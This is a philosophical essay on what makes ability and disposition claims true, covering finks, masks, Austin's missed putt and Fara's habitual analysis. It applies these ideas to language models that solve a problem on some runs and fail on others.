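# Habitual readings of ability claims, and what it means to say that an AI model can solve a problem

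## What do we say when we say that something can do something?

An ability ascription is a sentence of the form "S can A" or "S is able to A", such as "Anna can swim" or "this program can translate Finnish". People use such sentences to decide whom to hire and which tool to trust, but it is hard to say exactly what makes one true. "Anna can swim" is true even while she is asleep, and a golfer who can sink a short putt sometimes misses one. Philosophers have worked on the problem since at least G. E. Moore in 1912. In the 2000s, Michael Fara developed one answer, which compares ability ascriptions, and statements about what things tend to do, with sentences about habits. "Mary smokes when she gets home from work" is true even though she does not smoke on some evenings. The comparison now has a practical use for AI models, which often solve a problem on one attempt and fail the same problem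 on the next.

### Dispositions

Most of the philosophical work began with objects rather than people. A disposition is a property, such as fragility or solubility, that a thing can have without showing it. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. If it does break, the breaking is the disposition's manifestation, and the circumstance that triggers it is the stimulus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), such properties have puzzled philosophers because two objects can have different dispositions purely because of what they might do, whereas a difference in size or shape is already present and can be measured. Everyday words also leave details open, such as whether fragility covers splintering as well as shattering, or twisting as well as striking. To avoid these questions, philosophers specify the stimulus C and the manifestation M in a standard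 form, "x is disposed to M when C".

Abilities look similar to dispositions such as fragility. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, observe that English uses "can" for both ("the glass can break", "I can swim") and that people keep their abilities, as glasses keep their fragility, when nothing is happening. But a person can have either without the other. Someone may be able to dance a samba while reciting the alphabet and have no tendency to do it, and many people are disposed to miss their first deadline, which nobody calls an ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* uses "ability" only for powers that relate an agent to an action, so a glass has dispositions but no abilities. On that usage, one would have to decide whether an AI model is an agent before saying it has abilities. The same article separates the question of what an ability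 is from the question of what sentences with "can" mean, and one can ask what would make "the model can solve this problem" true without settling what kind of thing the model is.

Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed a short account of dispositions, the simple conditional analysis:

x is disposed to M when C if and only if x would M if C were the case.

The word "would" matters because a plain "if" doesn't cover untested cases. Rudolf Carnap had earlier used a plain "if" in his rule that when a thing is put into water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This rule leaves open whether a sugar lump that never touches water is soluble. A counterfactual conditional, a sentence about what would happen if something were so, covers that case too. On the standard theory, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if C were the case, x would M" is true when x does M in the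 possible situation in which C holds and which otherwise resembles the actual one as closely as possible. For the dry sugar lump, we imagine a world like ours in which somebody drops it into water, and ask whether it dissolves there.

### Finks and masks

In 1994 C. B. Martin published the cases that most philosophers now take to refute this analysis. *Conditional and Habitual Analyses of Disposition Ascriptions* (Yli-Vakkuri, 2010) retells them with gods. A benevolent god protects a fragile vase and would remove its fragility just before anything hit it. Nothing has hit it yet, so the god has not acted and the vase is still fragile. In the nearest situation in which something does hit it, the god acts and the vase survives. So "it is disposed to break when something strikes it" is true of the vase, but the conditional "it would break if something struck it" is false.

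The example also works in reverse. Suppose a malevolent god would make a sturdy vase fragile just before an impact. The vase would break if struck, but it is not fragile while it stands on its shelf, so the conditional is true even though the vase lacks the disposition. Philosophers use the term "fink" for a factor that adds or removes a disposition at the moment of the test.

*Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) gives an example that doesn't require a god. A live wire is disposed to deliver a fatal amount of current to anyone who touches it, but if it were attached to an ordinary circuit-breaker that was fast enough, the breaker would make the wire dead before it delivered that amount.

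One can resist the refutation by denying that the protected vase is fragile. Choi and Gundersen, who defend the simple analysis, respond this way to the case of a glass in protective packing. They hold that it is disposed to break when struck without the packing, but not disposed to break when struck. Lewis replies with a story about a sorcerer who watches over one glass from a production line, ready to cast a protective spell if anything strikes it. That glass matches every other glass on the line exactly, down to its smallest parts. If dispositions are intrinsic, meaning that they depend only on what a thing is like in itself (and on the laws of nature), then it is as fragile as the rest. Lewis admits that the simple analysis and the principle that dispositions are intrinsic both have some appeal, and that his story forces a choice between them. He gives up the analysis. His argument depends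 on the principle, so Choi and Gundersen can keep the analysis if they accept that a thing's dispositions can change with its surroundings.

Lewis proposed a repair. Roughly, a thing is disposed to break when struck if it has some intrinsic property, such as a certain microstructure, that would join with the striking to cause the breaking if the thing kept that property for long enough. This handles the benevolent god, who works by taking the property away, but not a poison swallowed with its antidote. The poison is disposed to kill whoever swallows it and keeps its chemical make-up throughout, yet the person survives. Philosophers call anything that blocks a disposition's manifestation without removing the disposition an antidote or a mask.

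Masks are common. *Dispositions and habituals* (Fara, 2005) gives the examples of wood, which is disposed to burn when heated but does not burn in a vacuum chamber, and of pastries that never go bad because a baker has lacquered them for the shop window. Packing material likewise masks the fragility of much valuable glassware. Lewis conceded that the simple analysis, though wrong as a definition, holds as a rough generalisation, since fragile things usually break when struck.

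### Abilities and the missed putt

The counterpart for abilities puts trying in the place of the stimulus:

S can A if and only if S would A if S tried.

The conditional analysis gets many cases right. Most people would succeed if they tried to raise an arm but not if they tried to clear a two-metre bar, and this matches what they are able to do. But the conditional can also be true of someone who lacks the ability, or false of someone who has it. Vetter and Jaster discuss Betty, who is in a coma and cannot raise her arm. If she tried, she would be out of the coma and her arm would go up, so the conditional is true of her even though she lacks the ability.

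The opposite failure matters more for anything that succeeds only some of the time. The best-known example comes from Austin's *Ifs and Cans* (1956), in which he imagines missing a very short putt and kicking himself because he could have holed it. He did try, so the closest situation in which he tries is the actual one, and there he misses. "He would have holed it if he had tried" is therefore false. But "he could have holed it" still seems true, which is why he is annoyed.

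When Austin says that he could have holed the putt he missed, he means in conditions exactly as they were, not on a smoother green or a calmer day. He adds that further attempts might confirm that he could have done it that time. He also considers the objection that something must have caused the miss and made him unable to succeed. He replies that a modern faith in scientific explanation may push us to agree, but that this faith is not part of the ordinary meaning of "can", and that a human ability is "inherently liable not to produce success, on occasion". This is evidence about how people use the word, and a determinist can accept all of it and still hold that every missed putt has a cause.

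Vetter and Jaster describe masked abilities, such as the ability to do a handstand, which a person keeps when drunk or on a shaky boat. Drink and the boat are identifiable obstacles, but Austin's golfer misses the putt without facing one. Austin only wonders, in a parenthesis, whether bad luck and bad form sometimes count as reasons.

### General and specific ability

A defender of the conditional analysis can answer by distinguishing two kinds of ability. A trained tennis player standing at the service line with ball and racquet can serve then and there, so she has the specific ability to serve. At home, with no racquet or court, she still knows how to serve, so she has the general ability but lacks the specific one. Austin draws a related distinction between having the ability, having the opportunity, and the "all-in" sense of "can", which requires both. A man who reads English but has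 no copy of *Emma* in the house has the ability to read it tonight but not the opportunity.

The defender can reply that "S would A if S tried" is an analysis of specific ability only. The golfer lacked the specific ability to hole that putt on that occasion, but he keeps his general ability to hole putts like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this reply without deciding whether it works. Vetter and Jaster show that if you try to pick up a coin and it slips from your fingers, the defender has to say that you were unable, in that situation, to pick up a coin lying in front of you. On this view, nobody could ever fail at something they had the specific ability to do, which is close to the opposite of what Austin took "can" to mean.

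The split also leaves general ability, which is what most people mean when they say that someone can putt, without an account. One proposal is that having a general ability consists in having the specific ability across a certain range of circumstances. But a good golfer misses in some of those circumstances, so a full account must also specify how many misses, and of which sort, are compatible with having the general ability. A single success is no more conclusive than a single miss. Anthony Kenny's example is a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime and cannot repeat it. P. H. Nowell-Smith, whose views Austin was criticising, held that to establish an ability we must show that the person has done things of similar difficulty often enough to rule out a fluke.

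### Strict, counterfactual and exception-tolerant sentences

The difficulty so far has come from using a conditional where we need a looser kind of sentence. Yli-Vakkuri uses one of Fara's examples, "Peter sings when he's in the shower", which we can compare with two stricter sentences.

"At every time when Peter is in the shower, he sings" is a strict generalisation, so it is false if he has showered even once in twenty years without singing. "If Peter were in the shower now, he would sing" is a counterfactual conditional about a single occasion. If he showered last Tuesday without singing, that may give us some reason to doubt the conditional, but it does not make it false. The conditional is false if Peter is in the shower now and is not singing, for the same reason that "he would have holed it if he had tried" is false of the golfer.

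"Peter sings when he's in the shower" behaves differently from both. It can be true even if he didn't sing on Tuesday because he had a sore throat, or is silent in the shower right now because he is listening for the doorbell. Linguists and philosophers call this kind of sentence a habitual. It reports a regular pattern in what one subject does and tolerates exceptions. It would be false if Peter hardly ever sang in the shower, but it doesn't state how often he must sing.

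Generics are closely related to habituals, but they generalise over a kind rather than over what one subject does. The generic "Ducks lay eggs" is true although no drake has ever laid one. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie describes generics as general claims about kinds that contain no explicit quantifier such as "all" or "most". Unlike some writers, she doesn't count habituals as generics, but both types of sentence leave the number of exceptions unstated.

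### Why a language model succeeds on some runs and fails on others

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A long answer to a mathematics problem may involve thousands of draws, and a different draw near the beginning can lead to a different line of reasoning and a different final answer. A run is one attempt at one problem, from prompt to final answer. Two runs on the same problem can therefore end differently even when the background conditions (the prompt, the sampling settings, the tools, the limits on time and tokens) are the same. Operators can remove most of this variation by switching off the random draw and always taking the most probable token. Rounding differences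 in the computation can still change the choice between tokens with nearly equal probabilities, and a repeatable answer can still be wrong. For most uses, it is therefore natural to describe a model's performance on a problem by its success rate, p, the probability that a run succeeds under stated conditions. If p is 0.9 and the runs are independent, the chance that ten runs all succeed is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so a tester who makes ten attempts will more likely than not see at least one failure.

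A golfer who sinks 90% of his short putts can sink short putts, by any ordinary standard, and nobody withdraws the claim when he misses one. For a language model, starting a run corresponds to the golfer's trying, and a failed run to his miss. If we judge models the same way, "the model can solve these problems" can be true even when some runs fail. If the claim instead meant that every run succeeds, a single wrong answer would make it false, and hardly any claim of this kind about a language model would be true.

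## How does Fara's habitual account allow for exceptions?

Habituals such as "Peter sings when he's in the shower" can be true despite exceptions, and so can statements about what a thing is disposed to do. Michael Fara used habituals to explain dispositions, first in his Princeton dissertation, *Dispositions and Their Ascriptions* (2001), and then in *Dispositions and habituals*. In 2008 he extended the account from the dispositions of things like glasses and poisons to people's abilities.

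### The analysis

In an early version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dispositions, Fara explains why he gave up on analyzing dispositions with conditionals. Modus ponens is the rule that lets one infer M from "if C, then M" and C. Disposition ascriptions don't obey it, because someone can swallow a poison that is disposed to kill whoever swallows it and survive thanks to an antidote. If conditionals always obey modus ponens, no conditional, however elaborate, can mean the same as a disposition ascription. Some philosophers reject that premise. Daniel Bonevac, Josh Dever and David Sosa argue that the conditional in the simple analysis may be of an unusual kind for which the rule fails.

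Habituals don't obey the rule either, since Peter may be in the shower now and not singing. This makes them a natural replacement, and Fara's analysis reads:

x is disposed to M when C if and only if there is some intrinsic property of x in virtue of which x Ms when C.

The last four words, "x Ms when C", are a habitual. An example is "the glass breaks when something strikes it", where the intrinsic property might be the glass's irregular atomic structure. "In virtue of" means that the property at least partly explains why the glass breaks when struck. Fara leaves open whether the property must also be among the causes of the breaking, as Lewis's analysis requires, and whether it may itself be a disposition. "In virtue of" also implies that the habitual is true, so a glass that breaks when struck in virtue of its structure does break when struck.

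The account includes the clause about the intrinsic property because a habitual can be true by accident. Fara's example is "It rains when I leave the house". With enough bad luck this could be true of somebody without anything in their make-up explaining the pattern, and it would not follow that the person or the weather had any disposition to bring it about.

The clause also deals with some stranger cases. Mark Johnston imagined a sturdy gold chalice and an angel who dislikes it so much that he would make it shatter if anyone dropped it. The chalice shatters when dropped, but the angel explains why, so the chalice is not disposed to shatter. A similar case of Lewis's is harder for Fara. A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man within earshot hates styrofoam and would tear the dish apart on hearing the sound. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this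 as an apparent counterexample to Lewis's own analysis, since the dish does not seem disposed to break when struck. But the dish's microstructure produces the sound, and so partly explains why the dish breaks. If a partial explanation is enough, Fara's analysis, like Lewis's, seems to count the dish as disposed to break.

### Permissible exceptions

An exception to "x Ms when C" is a case in which C holds and x does not M. Yli-Vakkuri reports Fara's rule for when a habitual is true:

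A habitual is true if and only if every exception to it is a permissible exception.

Suppose Peter takes thirty showers in a month and sings in twenty-seven of them. On one of the silent mornings he has a sore throat, on another he is listening for the doorbell, and on the third a guest is asleep in the next room. "Peter sings when he's in the shower" is true if all three are permissible exceptions and false if any of them is not.

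Fara's cases of masked dispositions work in the same way. Suppose a piece of wood has been heated only once, in a vacuum chamber, and did not burn because there was no oxygen. This is an exception to "it burns when heated", but the missing oxygen makes it a permissible one. The habitual is therefore true, the wood's chemistry explains why, and the wood is disposed to burn although it has never done so. Likewise, the baker's display pastries do not go bad, but their lacquer makes this a permissible exception to "they go bad when they lie around for too long".

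Yli-Vakkuri holds that which exceptions count as permissible varies with the speaker's intentions, much as what counts as "other things being equal" does, so the same case may be a permissible exception to one habitual but not to another. He allows that "John walks to school", another of Fara's examples, is true even if John gets there some other way in very bad weather. But if John's mother tells a neighbour that he walks to school even in the worst weather, his getting a lift in a snowstorm counts against what she said.

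### Why "normally" is not enough

Adding "normally", "typically" or "generally" to a habitual barely changes its meaning. In his dissertation Fara explained this by positing an unpronounced adverb inside habituals, with roughly that meaning. It is tempting to go further and offer a paraphrase:

x Ms when C if and only if, normally, if C then x Ms.

According to Yli-Vakkuri, Fara holds that "normally" is sometimes the wrong adverb for paraphrasing a habitual sentence, and that no other adverb would work either, because a conditional is the wrong sort of sentence for such an adverb to modify.

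Suppose Peter showers on ten mornings out of a hundred and sings on only one of those ten. "Peter sings when he's in the shower" is then false. But suppose we read "if Peter is in the shower, he sings" as a statement about each morning, using the "if" of elementary logic, which makes a conditional true whenever its if-clause is false. The statement is true on 91 of the hundred mornings: the one when he sings in the shower and the ninety when he doesn't shower. So "generally, if Peter is in the shower, he sings" comes out true. To get the right answer, we have to apply "generally" to the ten showers alone. The if-clause then only fixes which occasions count, as Lewis argued in 1975, and there is no conditional left for the adverb to modify. Yli-Vakkuri grants that this might appear to support Fara, but thinks that later work by the linguist Angelika Kratzer undermines it, because she treats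 the if-clauses of conditionals in general as fixing which cases count.

Another of Fara's examples, "Mary handles the mail from Antarctica", has only one clause, so it doesn't even appear to contain a conditional. We would have to make one up, such as "if a letter arrives from Antarctica, Mary handles it". The original sentence can be true in an office that has never had a letter from Antarctica, because dealing with such letters is part of Mary's job. With the plain "if", the made-up conditional is true there every day simply because no letter comes. But "if a letter arrives from Antarctica, the night porter handles it" is then true for the same reason, although the night porter does not handle the mail from Antarctica.

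A counterfactual conditional would do better, since Mary would deal with such a letter if it came and the porter wouldn't. Yli-Vakkuri argues that Fara's rule is equivalent to a counterfactual with "other things being equal" in front of it.

### Occasions that never arise

Fara's rule would have the same trouble with the night porter if it covered only what actually happens. His example is "This toaster oven crushes oranges when it's switched on", said of an oven that nobody ever switches on. Since the oven is never on, there are no actual exceptions, so every exception is trivially permissible and the sentence would, absurdly, be true.

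So possible occasions have to count as well as actual ones, but not every possible occasion can. What is possible does not depend on what actually happens, so if the rule covered every possible occasion, a true habitual would have been true whatever had happened. But "Peter sings when he's in the shower" could have been false, because Peter might have been a man who never sang.

Fara's solution borrows from the standard theory of counterfactuals. Among the possible worlds in which the when-clause is satisfied, we consider those closest to the actual one and count the exceptions there. For the oven, these are worlds in which somebody turns the switch. The oven heats up and crushes no oranges. Nothing excuses this exception, so it is not permissible and the sentence is false. For the mail, they are worlds in which a letter from Antarctica reaches the office. Mary deals with it, or perhaps she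 is ill that day and a colleague does, which would be a permissible exception. The night porter leaves it alone without an excuse, so the sentence about him is false.

Because no world is as close to the actual world as the actual world itself, only real occasions count if the when-clause has been satisfied even once in reality. If nothing has ever struck a vase, we consider possible blows. But if a vase has been struck just once, inside thick packing, and survived, that blow is the only case that counts. Whether "it breaks when struck" is true of that vase then depends entirely on whether one exception is permissible. We can therefore apply the rule with very little evidence, but only if we already know whether to classify a case like this as a permissible exception.

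### Which exceptions, and how many

Under the rule, whether a habitual is true depends on which exceptions occur, and there is no minimum success rate or maximum number of exceptions. If Peter has laryngitis for most of a month and sings in three of his thirty showers, the twenty-seven silent ones may all be permissible exceptions, and the habitual may still be true of him. By contrast, the philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman hold that a thing is disposed to M when C if it would M in a suitable proportion of the cases in which C holds. Whittle (2010) adapts their account of dispositions in *Dispositional Abilities*.

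Because the rule sets no number, a single impermissible exception also makes a habitual false, however many successes there are. Yet if Peter sang in twenty-nine of thirty showers and was silent in the last for no particular reason, most people would still say that he sings in the shower. The rule therefore matches the way people talk only if some exceptions are permissible without any special excuse.

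How often the exceptions occur also seems to matter. Fara writes in the encyclopedia that "John walks to school" would not be true if John drove most of the time. Yet those drives may differ from the occasional drive that we allow only in being more frequent. So whether an exception is permissible can depend on how many others there are, which means the account still involves quantity, though not a fixed threshold.

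Whittle discusses another of Fara's cases, a wooden barrel nailed to a restaurant floor. Fara holds that the barrel is not disposed to roll, because being nailed down is "a way of life" for it. The nails have removed the disposition, whereas the vacuum chamber only masks the wood's. But the lacquer on the display pastries is permanent too, and Fara counts those as still disposed to go bad. So permanence alone can't turn a mask into something that removes a disposition. Whittle objects that the barrel, considered apart from the nails, surely is disposed to roll, since it has this in common with other barrels and not with bricks. She suggests we can say both that the barrel is disposed to roll and that the barrel with its nails is not.

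Fara's verdict on the barrel fits the conclusion of his dissertation, where he argues that some dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that a thing can gain or lose them when its surroundings change. His analysis mentions an intrinsic property, but it still allows for extrinsic dispositions. Suppose two barrels are exactly alike except that one is nailed down. Both have the intrinsic property of being round, but only the loose one rolls when pushed, so only the loose one has an intrinsic property in virtue of which it rolls when pushed. Fara therefore rejects the principle that dispositions are always intrinsic, which Lewis relied on in his argument about the sorcerer's glass.

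### From dispositions to abilities

In a 2008 paper in the journal *Mind*, Fara applied the account to people. His purpose was to defend the view that free action requires the ability to do otherwise, and that we can have this ability even if determinism is true. The definition of ability, which Whittle quotes, can be put like this:

S has the ability to A in circumstances C if and only if S is disposed to A when S tries to A in C.

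Trying plays the same role for an ability that being struck plays for a glass's fragility. If we put Fara's analysis of dispositions into the definition, S has the ability if and only if S has some intrinsic property in virtue of which S does A when S tries to do A in C. This explains how someone with no tendency to dance a samba while reciting the alphabet can still have the ability, since she does it when she tries.

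Fara's account also explains masked abilities. Suppose a trained gymnast tries to do a handstand on the deck of a small boat in a swell and falls over. The simple conditional analysis would imply that she can't do handstands, just as it implied that Austin's golfer couldn't hole his putt. On Fara's account, the habitual "she does a handstand when she tries" is still true. She stays up in the gym, and her fall on the boat is a permissible exception because the deck was moving. The habitual is true because of her strength and trained sense of balance, which she keeps on the boat. She is still disposed to do a handstand when she tries, so she still has the ability, which the boat has masked. Vetter and Jaster treat drunkenness in the same way, because alcohol, though inside her body, leaves in place the mechanism that normally produces the handstand.

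Suppose that the boat's owner, who has never learned to do a handstand, tries one beside her, for the only time in his life, and falls too. The deck was moving under him as well. If that were enough to make his fall a permissible exception, every exception to "he does a handstand when he tries" would be permissible, and the sentence would be true of him. Fara could still use the clause about the intrinsic property to deny that the owner can do a handstand, because nothing in his muscles or training explains why such a sentence would be true. Or he could say that a moving deck makes a fall permissible only for someone who would have stayed up on a still one. That is the more natural reply, but it uses a conditional about the person to decide which exceptions are permissible.

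The case of Betty, who is in a coma and cannot raise her arm, needs a different treatment because she never tries to raise it, so there are no failed attempts to excuse. Fara replies that a thing has a disposition to M when C only if it can be in C. A rubber ball nailed to the wall, so that nobody can drop it, is then no more disposed to bounce when dropped than to melt when dropped. Betty cannot try, so she has no disposition to raise her arm when she tries, and therefore no ability to raise it. Vetter and Jaster, following the philosopher Randolph Clarke, object that this makes a ball's bounciness depend on whether it is nailed to a wall, and salt's solubility depend on its container. They conclude that abilities differ from dispositions here, because a ball can keep its disposition to bounce when nobody can drop it, but a person who cannot even begin an action lacks, in one important sense,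 the ability to perform it.

The words "in circumstances C" in Fara's definition affect many of these verdicts. Whittle's example is Sally, who sings well but freezes whenever her aunt is in the room. Even while her aunt is there, Sally has the ability to sing, because she generally sings when she tries. But she lacks the ability to sing in her aunt's presence, because she generally fails when she tries to do that. Likewise, if we count only the gymnast's attempts on rocking decks, she lacks the ability to do a handstand on a rocking deck. The deck's movement is then part of the test and no longer excuses her fall. Whittle argues that Fara's verdicts about masks hold only if C describes the situation the person happens to be in and is not part of the ability in question.

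People often care about the more specific ability. Whittle imagines Ben, a fine swimmer, tied to a chair while a child drowns in a lake. To decide whether to blame him, we need to know whether he could swim while tied to the chair, not whether he generally swims when he tries.

The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2013) adds that one can describe circumstances in more or less detail, and that Fara's definition needs a principled way to decide how much detail to include. The options Pruss finds least arbitrary are extremely detailed, such as the complete state of the universe just before the person decides. If we described the gymnast's circumstances that fully, they would cover only a single attempt, and a sentence about her habits would seem to add nothing to a report of whether she fell.

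## Does the habitual account say more than "other things being equal"?

Fara offered habituals as an alternative to conditionals. Yli-Vakkuri argues that a habitual means the same as a conditional with an escape clause such as "other things being equal". If so, Fara's account faces an objection that C. B. Martin made in 1994, in the paper that introduced finks.

### Martin's objection

Martin's example was a live wire attached to an electro-fink, a device that makes the wire dead as soon as a conductor touches it. "If a conductor touches it, current flows" is therefore false of the live wire. An obvious repair is to add "other things being equal" to the conditional. Martin asked which other things have to be equal. The clause must exclude the electro-fink and everything else that could keep a live wire from delivering its current, and these things seem to have in common only that they stop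 a live wire from behaving like one. We therefore need to know what "live" means before we can apply the clause. Martin accepted that the qualified conditional, read in this way, is equivalent to "the wire is live", but he denied that it explains "live" in simpler terms.

It may not be possible to replace "other things being equal" with a list of exceptions, because a complete list of finks, antidotes and other interferers might be infinite, as Schrenk (2010) points out in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*. Alexander Bird, who wrote about antidotes in 1998, agrees that the circumstances are "not finitely specifiable". Without a list, the clause may have no content. Kistler (2020), in *Laws, Exceptions and Dispositions*, discusses the same problem for scientific laws that have exceptions, and warns that "other things being equal, all F are G" might mean no more than "all F are G unless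 they are not".

### The argument in four steps

Yli-Vakkuri's argument starts from Fara's rule that a habitual is true if and only if every exception to it is permissible.

1. Only one sort of case can make "x Ms when C" false under this rule: a case in which C holds, x does not M, and the exception is not permissible. Now take the sentence "in every case that is not a permissible exception, if C holds then x Ms", with the plain "if" of elementary logic. Exactly the same sort of case makes it false, and no other does. The two are therefore logically equivalent.

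2. Fara also counts possible occasions, in the closest worlds where the when-clause is satisfied. So for every case that is not a permissible exception, x must M in all the closest worlds in which C holds in that case. But "x Ms in all the closest worlds in which C holds" is the standard truth condition for "if C were the case, x would M". If □→ stands for this counterfactual "if", the habitual is true when, for every case c that is not a permissible exception, C holds in c □→ x Ms in c.

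3. This is a counterfactual with an exemption for some unspecified range of cases. According to Yli-Vakkuri, it tells us exactly as much as "other things being equal, x would M if C were the case", where nobody has specified which things must be equal.

4. If we put this into Fara's analysis, the things disposed to M when C are those with some intrinsic property that makes it true that, other things being equal, they would M if C were the case. Whatever holds in virtue of something does hold, so the disposition implies the qualified conditional. Martin's question then returns. If we learn that a vase's microstructure is what makes the conditional true, we still don't know which blows the conditional covers.

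Step 2 is slightly stronger than Fara's wording. Under Fara's rule, once something has struck a vase, only the real blows count, whereas the formula also depends on whether the vase would have broken if something had struck it at any other moment. A single conditional matches Fara's rule: if x were ever in C, x would M in every case of C that is not a permissible exception. But this is still a counterfactual with an exemption, so the correction doesn't help Fara.

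Step 4 doesn't make the intrinsic property unnecessary either, since Fara still needs it for cases like Johnston's gold chalice. But we can't tell from the property which failures to excuse.

### Can "permissible" mean something definite?

A defender of Fara has most reason to contest step 3, because it assumes that "permissible exception" is as empty as "other things being equal". Fara himself objected to analyses that use "in normal conditions", and Kroll (2017) takes up his objection in *Teleological Dispositions*. If "normal" means common, such analyses give the wrong results, because masks are common. Fara is disposed to fall asleep when he is tired, but street noise sometimes keeps him awake, and a car's brakes stop its tyres from rolling down a hill. If "normal" means normal for something with the disposition in question, then normal conditions are just those in which x would M if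 C were the case, and the analysis is trivial. Kroll adds that if asked why a poison would normally kill the person who swallowed it, people would probably answer "because it is disposed to kill". "Permissible exception" needs a meaning that avoids both problems.

One candidate comes from the debate about laws. Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed that a law can have exceptions without being empty if, for each exception, some independent factor explains it. The factor must explain other things too, so that nobody can invent it just to save the law. The lack of oxygen in a vacuum chamber qualifies, since it explains both why the wood does not burn and why a candle goes out there.

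Kistler reports a damaging objection by John Earman and John Roberts. On this test it would be a law that, other things being equal, spherical objects conduct electricity. Glass marbles don't, but each marble's molecular structure is an independent factor that explains this and much else. If we used the same test for permissible exceptions to habituals, "this marble conducts electricity when connected to a battery" would be true. Requiring the factor to lie outside the object would make the marble's failure count against the sentence, but it would also exclude Peter's sore throat, which surely excuses him from singing in the shower.

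It seems, then, that no general formula picks out the permissible exceptions. We can still judge particular ones, often without relying on the disposition we are trying to establish. We know from other fires that burning uses up oxygen, so we can count a piece of wood's failure to burn in a vacuum as a permissible exception before we have decided whether that piece is disposed to burn. "Permissible" therefore has more content than Yli-Vakkuri allows, although that content comes from what we know about wood and fire and not from Fara's rule.

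Another problem is that Fara's rule allows for unlucky failures but has no way to discount lucky successes. Kroll, adapting an example from Manley and Wasserman, describes a concrete block that survives any blow except one of just the right force on just the right spot. For two seconds, by chance, anybody who struck the block would hit that spot with that force, but nobody is there to do it. The block is not disposed to shatter when struck, though it would shatter if somebody struck it then. Suppose that nobody has ever struck the block, and that in the closest worlds where somebody does, it happens during those two seconds. On Fara's rule there are then no exceptions to excuse, so "it shatters when struck" is true, and the block's weak spot helps to explain why.

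### Mary's cigarettes

A defender could give up the rule about exceptions and treat habituals as a starting point that needs no analysis. Everybody understands "Peter sings when he's in the shower", so explaining dispositions in terms of such sentences might be progress.

Yli-Vakkuri argues that Fara's account then fails on the same cases that refuted the conditional analyses. Suppose Mary is disposed to smoke when she gets home from work, but her roommates confiscate her cigarettes every time she comes in. Fara's analysis implies that she smokes when she gets home, but she doesn't. Similarly, the vase that a benevolent god protects is disposed to break when struck, and the analysis wrongly implies that it breaks when struck.

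With the rule in place, Fara can say that every confiscation is a permissible exception, so "Mary smokes when she gets home from work" is true. But the sentence would then be true of a woman who has never smoked at home. Ryan Wasserman's examples in *Dispositions and generics* (2011), as van Rooij and Schulz report them in *Natural kinds and dispositions* (2021), count against this. One can say that John is disposed to smoke when he is nervous but never does, whereas "John smokes when he is nervous, but he never smokes when he is nervous" sounds like a contradiction. Mary's case also differs from that of the mail from Antarctica, where the occasion has never arisen. A habitual can be true in that situation, but it is much harder to accept when the occasion arises every day and the person never does what the habitual describes.

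Some always-masked cases are less clear. The processor in Kroll's computer is disposed to overheat when it runs many demanding processes, but it never does, because it has a fan and a heatsink. Kroll counts this against Fara, since a processor that doesn't overheat under load has no property in virtue of which it does. But an engineer could naturally say "this chip overheats under load, so we fit a fan", probably thinking of what chips of that design do without one. Kroll also imagines an artefact so sophisticated that only makers clever enough to foresee its fragility could build it, and they fit a mask to each one as soon as it exists. Here there are hardly any unmasked examples, even possible ones, and "it shatters when struck" is harder to hear as true.

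The remaining option is to deny that Mary, the vase and the chip have these dispositions. Choi and Gundersen deny it of the vase, and Alan Hájek gives them some support. In *Minkish dispositions* he argues that finks refute the simple conditional as an account of everyday words such as "fragile", but not as an account of the philosophers' formula "disposed to M when C". The protected vase could then be fragile without being disposed to break when struck, and the false habitual would not be a counterexample to the habitual account. But if finks and masks don't refute the simple conditional analysis, Fara loses his main reason for replacing it with habituals.

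### Do we understand habituals without dispositions?

Even if there were a good answer to Mary's case, treating habituals as basic would help only if we could understand them without already understanding dispositions. One reason to think we can is that children and adults use habituals all the time without a theory of masks. Wasserman's contrast also suggests that the two kinds of sentence have different meanings, as they must if one is to explain the other.

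Some linguists, however, use dispositions to explain habituals. Following work by Nora Boneh and Edit Doron, *On habituals and dispositionals* (2016) proposes that simple habituals contain a silent operator. This operator generalises over repeated events in the relevant possible worlds, once a disposition to such repetition has shown itself in the actual world. If that is right, analysing dispositions in terms of habituals is circular. The proposal would also make a habitual false of a vase that nothing has ever struck, since its disposition would not yet have shown itself. This is only one of several theories, so the circularity isn't proven, but Fara's defenders can't simply assume that habituals are more basic than dispositions.

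Van Rooij and Schulz try to keep the generic idea and supply the missing theory. They think that Fara is right to look to generics, and that Yli-Vakkuri is right to be dissatisfied until somebody says what generics mean in a way that differs enough from a counterfactual. In their account, x is disposed to M when C if x belongs to some kind k and "ks M when C" is true because of a connection, normally a causal one, between the kind and the manifestation. They measure the strength of the connection like this:

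(P(M | k, C) − P(M | not k, C)) / (1 − P(M | not k, C))

P(M | k, C) is the probability that a thing of kind k shows M in condition C, and P(M | not k, C) is the same probability for things of the alternative kinds. Suppose 90% of sugar lumps dissolve when dropped into water, but only 5% of lumps of other materials do. The measure is 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89, and "sugar dissolves in water" is true if that value is high enough.

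Their account allows for exceptions without having to classify them as permissible or not. It also gives a reason for calling a chanterelle edible when nobody has tasted it, which is that people don't die of eating chanterelles. Mary is a harder case, because she belongs to no obvious kind of person whose members smoke when they get home. The chip also remains a problem. If every chip of its design has a fan, hardly any overheat under load, so the measure is close to zero. We could include situations in which the fan is missing, but then we need a reason for including them, which is Martin's question about the electro-fink in a new form.

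### Kroll's alternative: directedness

Kroll thinks that explaining dispositions through conditionals or habituals gets the order wrong. On his account, for an object to be disposed to break when struck is just for it to be in a state directed at the end that it breaks when struck. Any reliable link between dispositions and conditionals follows from this.

The word "end" suggests purposes, and Kroll expects some readers to think that he can't be serious. He replies with sentences about events in progress. "Steve is driving to Boston" can be true even if his car breaks down and he never arrives. It isn't enough that he would arrive if nothing interrupted him, because the same holds for a poor swimmer who sets out from Boston to swim the Atlantic and drowns after an hour. She would eventually have reached the other side if nothing, including drowning, had interrupted her, yet she was only trying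 to swim across the Atlantic, not swimming across it. Kroll concludes that an event counts as driving to Boston because it is directed at arriving there. "The universe is expanding" is his example of an event that is directed in this sense without having a goal, a function or a designer.

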